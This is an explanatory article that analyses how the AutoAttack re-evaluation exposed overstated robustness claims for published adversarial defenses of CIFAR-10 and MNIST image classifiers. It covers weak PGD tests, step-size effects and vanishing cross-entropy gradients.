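| Pang and colleagues 2020, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% | 11.52 | 21% |

The starred figures are from the March version of AutoAttack, because the August list that Croce and Hein keep with their code includes only the other Wang and Zhang model. The August attacks lowered that model's robust accuracy from 30.96% to 29.35%, so the true drop for the starred model is probably a little larger than the table shows.

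Eight of the ten papers had passed peer review at a major conference. ICLR 2020 had rejected the other two, by Zhang and Xu and by Kim and Wang. Peer reviewers normally judge a paper from its text and do not attack the model themselves, so acceptance was weak evidence that the reported robust accuracy was correct.

Six of the 13 models ended at about 1% accuracy or less under attack, whereas random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. An ordinary network with no defense also ends up near zero under these limits, so the six defenses gave practically no protection against this threat model. The two 2019 models by Pang and colleagues fell this low with a limit of only 0.02, about two-thirds of the usual 8/255, and adversarial training did not prevent it.

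The remaining seven defenses kept between 18% and 44% accuracy under attack. An undefended network would have done far worse, so these defenses had a real effect, though their designers overstated it. The 2020 defense by Pang and colleagues was tested in two versions. The version with only the new loss kept 0.00%, while the one that also used adversarial training kept 43.48%. Most of that robustness presumably came from adversarial training, which alone gives similar figures on other networks.

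### Points lost and share lost

A defense that failed almost completely can show a small drop in points if its reported robust accuracy was already low. Chan and colleagues reported only 15.5% for their model, and it lost 15.24 points. That drop ranks twelfth out of 13, but it was 98% of the model's reported robust accuracy. The Zhang and Xu model lost over twice as many points but a smaller share of its reported figure, and it kept 36.45% robust accuracy.

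The ten-point threshold has the same weakness, because it will tend to miss serious overstatements on datasets with many classes, where robust accuracy is low to begin with. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-100 model by Rice and colleagues fell from 28.1% to 18.95%. The drop is a third of the reported figure but only 9.15 points, so the model is missing from the table of large drops. The table does include the adversarially trained Pang model, which lost 21% of its reported figure.

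On MNIST the opposite happens, because the reported figures are close to 100% and a loss of a few points is a small share of them. Atzmon and colleagues reported 97.35% robust accuracy for their MNIST model, so an attacker could cause errors on 2.65% of the images. AutoAttack measured 90.85%, or errors on 9.15%. The drop of 6.5 points means that the known error rate more than tripled, which would matter more to someone who wanted to use the classifier than the 7% relative loss in accuracy.

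Which of the three measures is best depends on the purpose. Points are convenient for comparing models on the same dataset under the same limit, while the share lost is better for judging whether a defense had any effect.

### How the ranking changed

Large drops in accuracy would matter less if every model had lost about the same amount, because researchers could still have told which defenses were better. Comparing the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation limit of 8/255 shows whether the losses were similar.

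Besides the defenses above, four of the highest reported figures in this group came from modified versions of adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues and Alayrac and colleagues used extra unlabelled images, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained their network on a larger dataset, and Rice and colleagues stopped training early to avoid overfitting. The table lists the ten highest claims and, for comparison, the older model by Mądry and colleagues.

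| Defense | Reported | Rank by reported figure | AutoAttack | Rank by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, higher claim | 66.9% | 2 | 29.07%* | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, lower claim | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58.0% | 6 | 53.42% | 4 |
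| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4% | 7 | 54.92% | 3 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 8 | 34.22% | 19 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.30% | 9 | 56.03% | 2 |
| Pang and colleagues 2020, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 10 | 43.48% | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

Four of the five highest claims fell by more than 20 points, and all four ended below the 44.04% of the model by Mądry and colleagues. Only Carmon and colleagues, in third place, had a figure that roughly held. In total, 16 of the models had reported figures above Mądry and colleagues' 47.04%, and AutoAttack confirmed that order for only nine of them. (For the other seven it found less robustness than adversarial training had given two years earlier.)

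A researcher who built on the defenses with the highest reported robustness would probably have chosen wrongly. The three most robust models under AutoAttack had all used extra data in some form, which suggests a direction for further work. The reported ranking suggested quite different directions, such as blending labels or scattering features.

The four former leaders had clean accuracy between 89.98% and 92.82%, compared with 87.14% for the model by Mądry and colleagues, so they had seemed to improve accuracy on both ordinary and altered images. Across the whole l-infinity CIFAR-10 group, all nine models with clean accuracy above 89.7% lost more than 15 points of robust accuracy, while Carmon and colleagues' model, at 89.69%, lost 2.97. With the methods of the time, high clean accuracy under this threat model was a reason to recheck the robustness figure, though not proof of an error.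 Checking only the models with high clean accuracy would have missed some errors, since the k-winners-take-all network lost 33.90 points with a clean accuracy of only 79.28%.

The rankings also changed on MNIST, but less. Of the nine models, the one by Atzmon and colleagues had the highest reported robust accuracy but came fifth under AutoAttack. Jang and colleagues had reported 94.61%, five points more than Mądry and colleagues, but their model fell from fourth place to seventh, behind the Mądry model.

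### The models with small drops

Most of the 36 models without a large drop used adversarial training or a closely related method. The exceptions include two models by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which were trained with a penalty on sharp curvature in the loss, and two MNIST models trained so that their robustness could be proved mathematically. Several of the models with large drops also used variants of adversarial training.

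The two groups differ more clearly in how well ordinary PGD already worked on them. Croce and Hein ran PGD on each model with the cross-entropy loss, 100 iterations and five starting points. Of the 25 models in the ranking above, 16 had small drops, and on 15 of those, PGD with a step size of a quarter of ε came within five points of the AutoAttack figure. It left the model by Mądry and colleagues with 44.83% accuracy, less than a point above AutoAttack. The same attack left the Zhang and Xu model with 71.42%, about 35 points too high. So a reasonably long PGD attack on a typical adversarially trained network overestimated its robustness by only a few points.

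The drop from a defense's reported accuracy to its accuracy under AutoAttack measures the quality of the original test and only indirectly the quality of the defense. For the sixteenth model, by Ding and colleagues, the PGD and AutoAttack results differed by almost nine points, but the drop was only 5.74 points because the reported 47.18% was already below the accuracy PGD left. A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues resisted PGD on cross-entropy almost completely, keeping 78.94% accuracy compared with 81.30% on clean images, while AutoAttack left 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their own test must have avoided the problem.

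The same reasoning explains the single exception, Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. They reported 52.81% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. Croce and Hein's PGD runs left the model's accuracy at 55.47% or higher. Qin and colleagues must therefore have used an attack much stronger than ordinary PGD, so AutoAttack did not lower their figure further.

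Both 52.84% and the designers' lower figure are upper limits on the model's robustness, so the lower one is the one to use if they refer to the same network and images. The model by Alayrac and colleagues is a similar case, with a drop of only 0.27 points. Both teams had used a lot of computation in their original tests to get accurate figures, and their figures were the most reliable among the leading CIFAR-10 models.

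### How each attack did alone

Croce and Hein also ran each of the four attacks separately on every model, so we can count how many of the reported figures one attack could have corrected. The table below uses the March results on 33 models, when Auto-PGD on the DLR loss and FAB were still untargeted. An attack counts as finding a large drop if it alone put the model more than ten points below its reported figure. The last column gives each attack's worst failure, which is the largest gap between a model's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the best single attack.

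| Attack | Beat the reported figure (of 33) | Large drops found alone (of 13) | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 22 | 6 | 85.6 points |
| Auto-PGD on the DLR loss | 28 | 12 | 10.8 points |
| FAB | 29 | 11 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 13 | 2 | 70.6 points |

Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, the closest of the four attacks to what most designers had used, lowered two-thirds of the reported figures. But 16 of those 22 reductions were under ten points, and it missed seven of the 13 large drops, so improving PGD without changing the loss could not correct most of the serious errors. Its worst failure was on the 2020 model by Pang and colleagues that did not use adversarial training, where it left 85.58% accuracy and FAB left 0.03%. A tester using only this attack would have judged the model far more robust than its designers had claimed.

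Auto-PGD on the DLR loss was the most dependable attack, although FAB beat one more of the reported figures. In March it missed only one large drop, on the Kim and Wang model, where its result was 8.8 points below the reported figure, just short of the threshold. Both Auto-PGD on the DLR loss and FAB did worst on the k-winners-take-all network, where the former left 31.27% accuracy and Square Attack left 20.44%.

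Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, performed worst on the model by Chan and colleagues, leaving it with 71.76% robust accuracy. Two gradient-based attacks broke the same model almost completely. One of them, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, left it with 1.20%.

Square Attack was more useful on MNIST than these total counts indicate. In March it lowered accuracy below the reported figure for all six MNIST models, and no other single attack left a lower accuracy on any of them. For example, it left the model by Mądry and colleagues with 88.58% accuracy, below the reported 89.62%, while even the targeted version of Auto-PGD left 90.57%.

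On CIFAR-10, Square Attack alone lowered robust accuracy below the reported figure for only seven of 27 models, all of which had large drops under the full set of attacks. Square Attack is usually weak on this dataset, so a result even slightly below the designers' own white-box figure meant that the original evaluation was flawed. For the Wang and Zhang model with the higher reported accuracy, Square Attack's result was 0.23 points below the reported figure, and the full set of attacks lowered accuracy by another 37.6 points.

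## Which drops came from original tests that were too weak?

A defense's reported robust accuracy can be too high because its designers stopped a suitable attack too early, or because they used an attack that could not work on that defense. More computation corrects the first problem but does little for the second.

Croce and Hein did not sort the drops by cause, but their tables allow a rough calculation. Besides AutoAttack, they ran six versions of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Each version ran for 100 iterations from each of five starting points. The lowest robust accuracy among the six is a generous estimate of what a careful tester could have achieved with ordinary PGD. Subtracting it from the reported accuracy gives the part of the drop that PGD finds. The rest of the drop comes from AutoAttack.

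PGD alone comes close to the AutoAttack figure for four of the 13 models with large drops. Two are the ensembles in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The third is the network with separated classes in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019). The fourth is the network with image-like gradients in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019).

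| Defense | Reported | Best PGD | AutoAttack | Points found by PGD | Points added by AutoAttack | PGD's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues 2019, no adversarial training | 30.4% | 0.17% | 0.00% | 30.23 | 0.17 | 99% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 1.89% | 0.26% | 13.61 | 1.63 | 89% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 4.39% | 0.28% | 27.93 | 4.11 | 87% |
| Pang and colleagues 2019, with adversarial training | 34.0% | 5.44% | 1.02% | 28.56 | 4.42 | 87% |
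| Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | 64.25% | 20.23% | 0.00% | 44.02 | 20.23 | 69% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 34.19% | 18.50% | 18.21 | 15.69 | 54% |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 51.29% | 34.22% | 5.94 | 17.07 | 26% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 62.52% | 36.45% | 6.18 | 26.07 | 19% |
| Wang and Zhang, higher claim | 66.9% | 61.03% | 26.93% | 5.87 | 34.10 | 15% |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 57.31% | 36.64% | 3.29 | 20.67 | 14% |
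| Wang and Zhang, lower claim | 58.6% | 54.96% | 29.35% | 3.64 | 25.61 | 12% |
| Pang and colleagues 2020, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 85.67% | 0.00% | 0 | 31.40 | 0% |
| Pang and colleagues 2020, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 56.01% | 43.48% | 0 | 11.52 | 0% |

For the two 2020 models, accuracy under PGD was higher than the designers had reported, so the whole drop is attributed to AutoAttack. The 26.93% for the higher Wang and Zhang claim is the August result, which replaces the March figure of 29.07% used earlier.

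Over all 13 models, PGD accounts for about 187 of the 400 points lost, or 47%. It also accounts for more than half the drop for the models by Taghanaki and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. But PGD leaves the first with 20% accuracy and the second with 34%, while AutoAttack leaves them with 0% and 18.5%, so a tester who relied on PGD would still have greatly overestimated the robustness of both.

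The split shows which attack would have been enough, but not why the original test failed. If PGD lowers a model's robust accuracy from 30% to near zero, the designers may have used too few iterations, a poor step size or a single starting point, or they may have tested a different network. Their papers help narrow down the cause.

### Three networks trained to disagree

Pang and colleagues combined three small networks and averaged their output probabilities. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, especially similar ones, so an ensemble of similar networks adds little protection. They therefore trained the three together, with a term that rewards different predictions for the wrong classes and agreement on the right one.

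For each image, the method takes each network's nine probabilities for the wrong classes and scales them into a vector of length 1. The diversity of the ensemble is

D = det( MᵀM )

where the columns of M are the three vectors. D equals the squared volume of the box they span. It is 0 if two networks spread their remaining probability in the same way and 1 if the three vectors are at right angles. Training minimises the sum of the three cross-entropy losses minus

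α · H + β · log D

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The main experiments used α = 2 and β = 0.5. The entropy term is necessary because, as Pang and colleagues proved, without it the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves nothing to disagree about.

In the ideal solution, each network divides its remaining probability among a different three wrong classes. Given a picture of a dog, all three networks might assign 0.7 to dog, with one putting 0.1 each on car, frog and ship, another on plane, truck and cat, and the last on bird, deer and horse. A change that pushes one network towards frog should then affect the other two less, and Pang and colleagues did find that adversarial examples transferred less well between the networks. However, a white-box attacker doesn't depend on transfer, because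 they can use the gradient of the averaged output, which combines all three networks.

The reported 30.4% came from PGD with ten iterations and a step size of ε/10, at ε = 0.02. Ten such steps add up to ε, half the width of the allowed range. If the search starts from the original image, a colour value reaches its limit only if all ten steps go the same way, and a single reversed step leaves it 0.8ε away from where it started. With a random start, a value that begins at its lower limit can get no further than its value in the original image.

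One of the six PGD versions that Croce and Hein ran had the same step size of ε/10 and no momentum. With ten times as many iterations and five starting points, it reduced accuracy to 0.36%. Both papers report 93.44% clean accuracy, so the network was probably the same. The extra computation is therefore the most likely explanation for nearly the whole drop.

The 34.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training came from the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start, again with ten steps of ε/10. Accuracy under PGD was 36.2%, perhaps because offsetting the random start used up some of its few steps. With the same step size but 100 iterations from five starting points, accuracy fell to 7.27%.

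### Features pushed apart

Mustafa and colleagues observed that a network's internal features for different classes lie close together, so a small change to an image can move it from one class to another. They first trained a network normally, then added a loss that keeps the features of each class together and away from those of other classes. They applied this loss at several layers as well as at the output.

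Mustafa and colleagues also used ten steps of ε/10 in their iterative attacks, at ε = 0.03. It is unclear where Croce and Hein got the 32.32% they list. Mustafa and colleagues report 27.2% under PGD without adversarial training and 46.7% with it, and their code page now gives 31.10%. The choice of figure hardly matters to the split, since PGD accounts for between 85% and 91% of the drop from any of them.

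More iterations were not enough here. With the step size still at ε/10, Croce and Hein's PGD left 17.04%, and raising the step size to ε/4 left 13.79%. Only steps of 2ε brought accuracy down to 4.39%. (They also attacked at 8/255, which is slightly larger than 0.03, but the difference is about a third of a colour step.)

Croce and Hein liken PGD with steps of 2ε to an informed random search. They suspect that models on which such large steps work best have a loss surface unsuited to normal gradient steps. The original test of this defense was too short, but the defense probably also made the gradients somewhat harder to follow.

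### Gradients trained to look like images

Researchers had noticed that the gradient of a robust network's loss with respect to the image looks a little like the image itself, whereas an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. Chan and colleagues asked whether training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust.

The defense adapts the method of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Here the discriminator is trained to tell real training images from the classifier's gradients, which a small adaptor layer first converts to the range of image values. The classifier is trained both to label images correctly and to fool the discriminator. Training took 217 seconds per pass through the data, against 704 for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

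Chan and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from earlier work by Etmann and colleagues:

ρ(x) ≤ |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖ + C / ‖g‖

Here ρ is the distance from image x to the decision boundary, estimated by treating the network as linear, g is the gradient of the top class's lead over the runner-up, and C is a constant. The first term on the right grows as g lines up with x. But this term is part of an upper limit on ρ, and raising that limit does not make the network more robust. Chan and colleagues acknowledged gaps between the theory and their method and relied on experiments.

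Those experiments used PGD at ε = 8/255 with 5, 10 and 20 iterations, and the paper does not state the step size.

| Training method | 5 iterations | 10 iterations | 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise added to images | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Image-like gradients | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Image-like gradients and one-step adversarial training | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
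| Seven-step adversarial training | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

The accuracy of the network with image-like gradients nearly halved each time the number of iterations doubled. Under the 2019 guidelines, this is a clear sign that the attack had not finished when testing stopped at 15.5%. With 100 iterations from five starting points, the best PGD version reduced its accuracy to 1.89%. The noise-trained network's accuracy declined in the same way, so noise alone was enough to slow a short attack. Chan and colleagues' method also added noise during training.

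They checked for gradient masking. The model was more accurate on adversarial examples made on other networks than on those from the white-box attack, so they concluded that their defense did not rely on masking. This is consistent with the later results, in which PGD broke the model using its own gradients. But the check only compares attacks with each other, so it cannot reveal that the best of them ran for too few steps.

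Their strongest claim was for the combination with one-step adversarial training, which at 20 iterations scored 0.8 points above seven-step adversarial training. Croce and Hein tested only the version without adversarial training, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the 46.7%. But between 10 and 20 iterations, the combination lost 5.1 points while seven-step adversarial training lost 1.4, so a few more iterations could easily have put seven-step adversarial training ahead.

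### When a longer PGD run makes the figure worse

Wang and Zhang reported 66.9% robust accuracy for the stronger of their two models. AutoAttack lowered this to 26.93%, but the best PGD version lowered it only to 61.03%, and even that drop depended on an unusual step size. The other five PGD versions left between 67.71% and 69.63%, which is higher than the reported figure.

The same holds for their other model and for those by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, and Kim and Wang. On all five, PGD with a step size of ε/10 or ε/4 left accuracy above the figure the designers had reported, even with 500 updates per image. Only steps of 2ε brought it lower, and AutoAttack then reduced it by at least another 17 points. The designers had used attacks at least as strong as a long PGD run with a normal step size, so more iterations would not have exposed the problem.

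The share credited to PGD therefore depends on allowing steps of 2ε. Without them, PGD finds nothing on these five models, and its share for the network by Xiao and colleagues falls from 54% to 48%. Smaller steps worked better on Chan and colleagues' model, where plain PGD left 1.89% robust accuracy with steps of ε/10 or ε/4 but 9.67% with steps of 2ε. No single step size would have worked for all 13 models.

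### Small drops in adversarially trained models

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the choice of PGD settings changes measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points at most. The model by Mądry and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, which fell to 44.81% under the best PGD version and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The best PGD version therefore accounted for 2.23 points of the 3.00-point drop.

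The number of iterations matters most when it is very low. In the table above, the network that Chan and colleagues trained with seven-step adversarial training lost 8.2 points between 5 and 10 iterations but 1.4 between 10 and 20. Its clean accuracy is close to that of the model by Mądry and colleagues, which kept about 45% after 100 iterations. If the two networks are comparable, testing such a model with 20 iterations gives an accuracy about one point too high, and testing it with 10 gives one about two or three points too high.

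A poor step size raises the measured accuracy by a similar amount. For the Mądry model, accuracy under plain PGD was 44.83% with steps of ε/4 and 46.46% with steps of 2ε, which jump between the limits and rarely settle on the best values in between. The model by Shafahi and colleagues was more sensitive. Its accuracy under PGD ranged from 43.63% to 48.83%, depending on the step size and momentum. A designer could have reported any of these figures in good faith, and the reported 46.19% falls within that range.

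Restarts lowered accuracy less on CIFAR-10 than on handwritten digits. Running Auto-PGD on cross-entropy five times instead of once lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 44.75% to 44.56%. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered the accuracy of their digit model from 90.57% to 89.40% and that of a model by Wong and colleagues from 86.68% to 84.74%.

The average gain from Auto-PGD's automatic step size is small. In Croce and Hein's final evaluation, with the same number of iterations and restarts, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 l-infinity models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD, compared with 54.84% under the most reliable fixed setting, momentum with a step size of ε/4.

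Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average accuracy by another 5.5 points, to 48.53%. About two of those points come from one model, which Pang and colleagues published in 2020 and trained without adversarial training. Its accuracy fell from 85.58% to 0.49%.

The choice of loss function also matters for many of the small drops. Carmon and colleagues' model lost 2.97 points of robust accuracy, almost the same as the Mądry model, but the best PGD version only reduced it from 62.5% to 61.79%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 61.47% with cross-entropy, 60.64% with the untargeted DLR loss and 59.54% with the targeted DLR loss, which is within one image in 10,000 of the full AutoAttack result.

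Carmon and colleagues' model is the more typical of the two. Excluding Qin and colleagues' model, whose robust accuracy did not fall, 15 CIFAR-10 models had small drops at a limit of 8/255. PGD accounts for more than half the drop in only three of them. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of ten of the 15 by 0.2 to 2.6 points. It did not lower the figure for the other five, because their designers had already reported a lower robust accuracy than any of the six PGD versions reached.

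Errors of this size can change the order of two similar models, though they don't make a useless defense look good. For example, Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 45.90% robust accuracy under the best PGD version, about a point more than the Mądry model, but 43.21% under AutoAttack, nearly a point less than the Mądry model.

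## How did the logits hide adversarial examples?

A longer PGD run doesn't help if the gradient it follows is zero. The cross-entropy loss gives a zero gradient once the correct class's logit is far enough above the others, even when a tiny change to the image would fool the classifier. This happened with at least two of the models that Croce and Hein tested, and probably with a third.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

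A small rise in the logit of a wrong class i increases the loss by pᵢ times the rise. A small rise in the logit of the correct class k reduces the loss by (1 − pₖ) times the rise. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓ L = −(1 − pₖ) ∇zₖ + Σᵢ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − pₖ equals the sum of the pᵢ, and the formula simplifies to

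∇ₓ L = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇zₖ)

Each bracket is the direction in which class i gains fastest on the correct class, and it is weighted by the probability of class i. If the correct class has a probability of 0.999, the weights of all the wrong classes add up to only 0.001.

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it takes the same step even if the gradient is a million times smaller. It fails, however, when the gradient rounds to zero. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number and cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If the correct logit exceeds a wrong one by d, the probability of the wrong class is at most e⁻ᵈ, which rounds to zero once d is above about 104. When every wrong class is that far behind, every entry of the gradient is exactly zero and has no sign to follow, so PGD stays where it started.

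Rounding distorts the gradient's direction well before that point. In single precision, a number less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ below 1 rounds to 1, so with a lead of more than about 17, 1 − pₖ becomes zero while the pᵢ are still positive. Software that uses the first formula then loses the term for the correct class, and the attack pushes the wrong logits up but no longer pushes the correct one down. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines such rounding errors for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after they succeed, and derives a scaling factor for the logits that minimises the relative error.

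In half precision, the whole gradient can vanish at a smaller lead, about 17, because the smallest positive number the format can represent is about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

### One classifier at two scales

Suppose a three-class classifier gives an image logits of 200, 80 and 50, and the first class is correct. Dividing the logits by 100 gives 2, 0.8 and 0.5.

| | Logits 200, 80, 50 | Logits 2, 0.8, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
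| Predicted class | first | first |
| Probabilities in single precision | 1, 0, 0 | 0.656, 0.198, 0.146 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0 | 0.42 |
| Weights of the two wrong classes in the gradient | 0 and 0 | 0.198 and 0.146 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | −120 | −1.2 |
| DLR loss | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The exact probabilities of the wrong classes in the first column are about 8 × 10⁻⁵³ and 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, both too small for single precision. An attacker using cross-entropy gets no direction from the first version of the classifier and a usable one from the second, although both classify every image the same way. Double precision would also solve the problem here, since it can store numbers as small as about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

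The DLR loss is the same in both columns because its denominator cancels the scale. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, shrinks by a factor of 100. Its gradient is ∇zₘ − ∇zₖ, where m is the wrong class with the highest logit and k is the correct class. The gradient shrinks by the same factor but keeps its direction, and PGD uses only the direction. The gradient isn't multiplied by a probability, so it doesn't approach zero when the classifier is confident.

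Larger logits can still affect an attack that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss if the attack weighs the loss against the size of the change, because they shift that balance. Croce and Hein also point out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask the loss's gradient. In their tests on the l-infinity models, the Carlini-Wagner loss was never more than five points better than DLR but up to 21 points worse. The largest gap was on the Wang and Zhang model with the higher claimed robustness, where the best PGD version reduced accuracy to 56.71% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and to 35.15% with DLR. Softmax saturation cannot explain that gap, since neither loss uses softmax.

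### Three defenses under three losses

Three defenses show most clearly what happens when an attacker stops using cross-entropy. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, trained the position of the decision boundary directly. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, trained with a different loss (the earlier tables date this defense to 2020, when it appeared at ICLR). Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, added a new kind of layer to a digit classifier.

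The table gives, for each loss, the lowest robust accuracy that any of the six PGD versions reached. The attacks are otherwise the same, so the differences between the three columns come from the loss. The model by Mądry and colleagues is there for comparison.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
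| Atzmon and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 78.94% | 40.21% | 44.45% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang and colleagues 2020, no adversarial training | 85.67% | 0.47% | 0.47% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Pang and colleagues 2020, with adversarial training | 56.01% | 44.36% | 44.87% | 43.48% | 55.0% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | 20.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.25% |

On the Mądry model, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses by a small margin. On the other four models, accuracy was 12 to 85 points higher under attacks using cross-entropy than under attacks using the Carlini-Wagner loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss was at least as strong as DLR on all four, so an attacker needed a loss computed directly from the logits, but it didn't have to cancel their scale.

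### A boundary trained without regard to scale

The decision boundary of a class is the set of inputs where its logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. For each training image, the method by Atzmon and colleagues finds a point on this boundary and calculates how changing the network's weights would move it. The method then adjusts the weights to keep the boundary at least a chosen distance from the image. For the CIFAR-10 model, that distance was 0.045, about one and a half times the attack limit of 0.031.

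The training loss measures distances between images and contains no probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 would not move the decision boundary, so the loss does not directly keep the logits small.

Croce and Hein used this model to test the effect of scale. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy against 1,000 test images. At the original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored usable gradients, and PGD then gave a much lower, more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. The division doesn't change the model's predictions, so the adversarial examples PGD found after it also fool the original model.

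Their results on the full test set fit this explanation. All six PGD versions on cross-entropy left exactly 78.94% accuracy, as did Auto-PGD with five starting points. Attacks with such different step sizes would be unlikely to leave identical accuracy if they were moving away from their starting points. The random starting points themselves probably caused most of the 2.36-point drop from clean accuracy. A single run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, as in AutoAttack, left 79.67%.

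Atzmon and colleagues had nearly missed the same problem. They first tested with cross-entropy and measured 79.74% robust accuracy. While revising the paper, they found that PGD on the margin loss, another name for the Carlini-Wagner loss, reduced this to 43.17%, and they published both figures. They attributed the weakness to large gradients at the decision boundary, which would make the correct class's lead grow quickly with distance from the boundary.

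If they had published only the first figure, the drop under AutoAttack would have been 39.5 points instead of 2.95. They would also have drawn a different conclusion from their comparison with networks of the same design trained with two established forms of adversarial training. Those networks kept between 46.58% and 51.36% accuracy under the margin attack. The new method scored lower than all of them under that attack, although it had scored far higher under cross-entropy.

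The same training method didn't produce this problem on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where the two losses gave 38.45% and 38.54%. The size of the logits must therefore also depend on the network, so a designer cannot rule out the problem by testing the method on one architecture.

### A fixed centre for each class

Pang and colleagues objected to the softmax function because it makes the loss depend only on differences between logits. Training can then keep lowering the loss by moving images' features further out, which spreads each class thinly. They wanted each class to form a dense cluster because they thought robust learning needs many similar examples.

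Their method assigns each class a fixed centre μ in the space of the network's final features. The centres all lie at a distance of 10 from the origin and as far apart in angle as possible. With four classes, they would be the corners of a regular tetrahedron. If f is the feature vector of an image of class k, the training loss is

L = ½ ‖f − μₖ‖²

and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. Its logits are the negative squared distances, zᵢ = −‖f − μᵢ‖².

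With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centres is 100 + 100 + 200/9, or about 222. If an image's features fall exactly on the correct centre, the correct logit is 0 and every other logit is −222. Tramèr and colleagues found similar values in the trained network, where the highest logit was usually near 0 and the rest were near −200. That gap is about twice the largest that can be handled in single precision, so the cross-entropy gradient is zero. A single run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss reduced it to 0.00%.

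Scale explains the difference between those two results, but it doesn't explain the reported 31.4%. Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy was a poor match for their network, and their PGD attack maximised their own training loss instead, pushing the features away from the correct centre. (Tramèr and colleagues describe the original attacks as using cross-entropy. The later measurements support Pang and colleagues' account, because PGD on cross-entropy would have left far more than 31.4%.)

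The new objective was also flawed, because moving the features away from the correct centre does not necessarily bring them closer to a wrong one. Suppose they start at the correct centre, at a distance of 10 from the origin, and move straight outwards to a distance of 20. Their squared distance to the correct centre rises from 0 to 100, so the attack appears to be working. But their squared distance to every other centre rises from 222 to 544, so the correct class's lead doubles from 222 to 444.

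An appendix to the paper describes a better objective, the squared distance to the correct centre minus the squared distance to the nearest wrong one. The appendix calls it the best choice for causing a wrong answer, but the PGD attack did not use it. On these logits, it equals the Carlini-Wagner loss apart from a factor of one half, and every version of PGD that Croce and Hein ran with that loss reduced accuracy to below 2%.

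Pang and colleagues did use the better objective in a separate attack that searches for the smallest l2 change. Against a 32-layer version of their network, the attack needed an average change of 0.17. The average was 0.07 for an ordinarily trained network, and 0.63 and 0.68 for two adversarially trained ones. By this measure, the defended network was much closer to the undefended one than to the adversarially trained ones, a sign that the PGD figures were too high.

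Their test for gradient masking could not expose the flaw because it checked the gradients but not the choice of objective. It compared PGD with an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and both attacks used the same objective. With more computation, the second attack's results moved closer to those of PGD, which the researchers took as evidence that the robustness was real.

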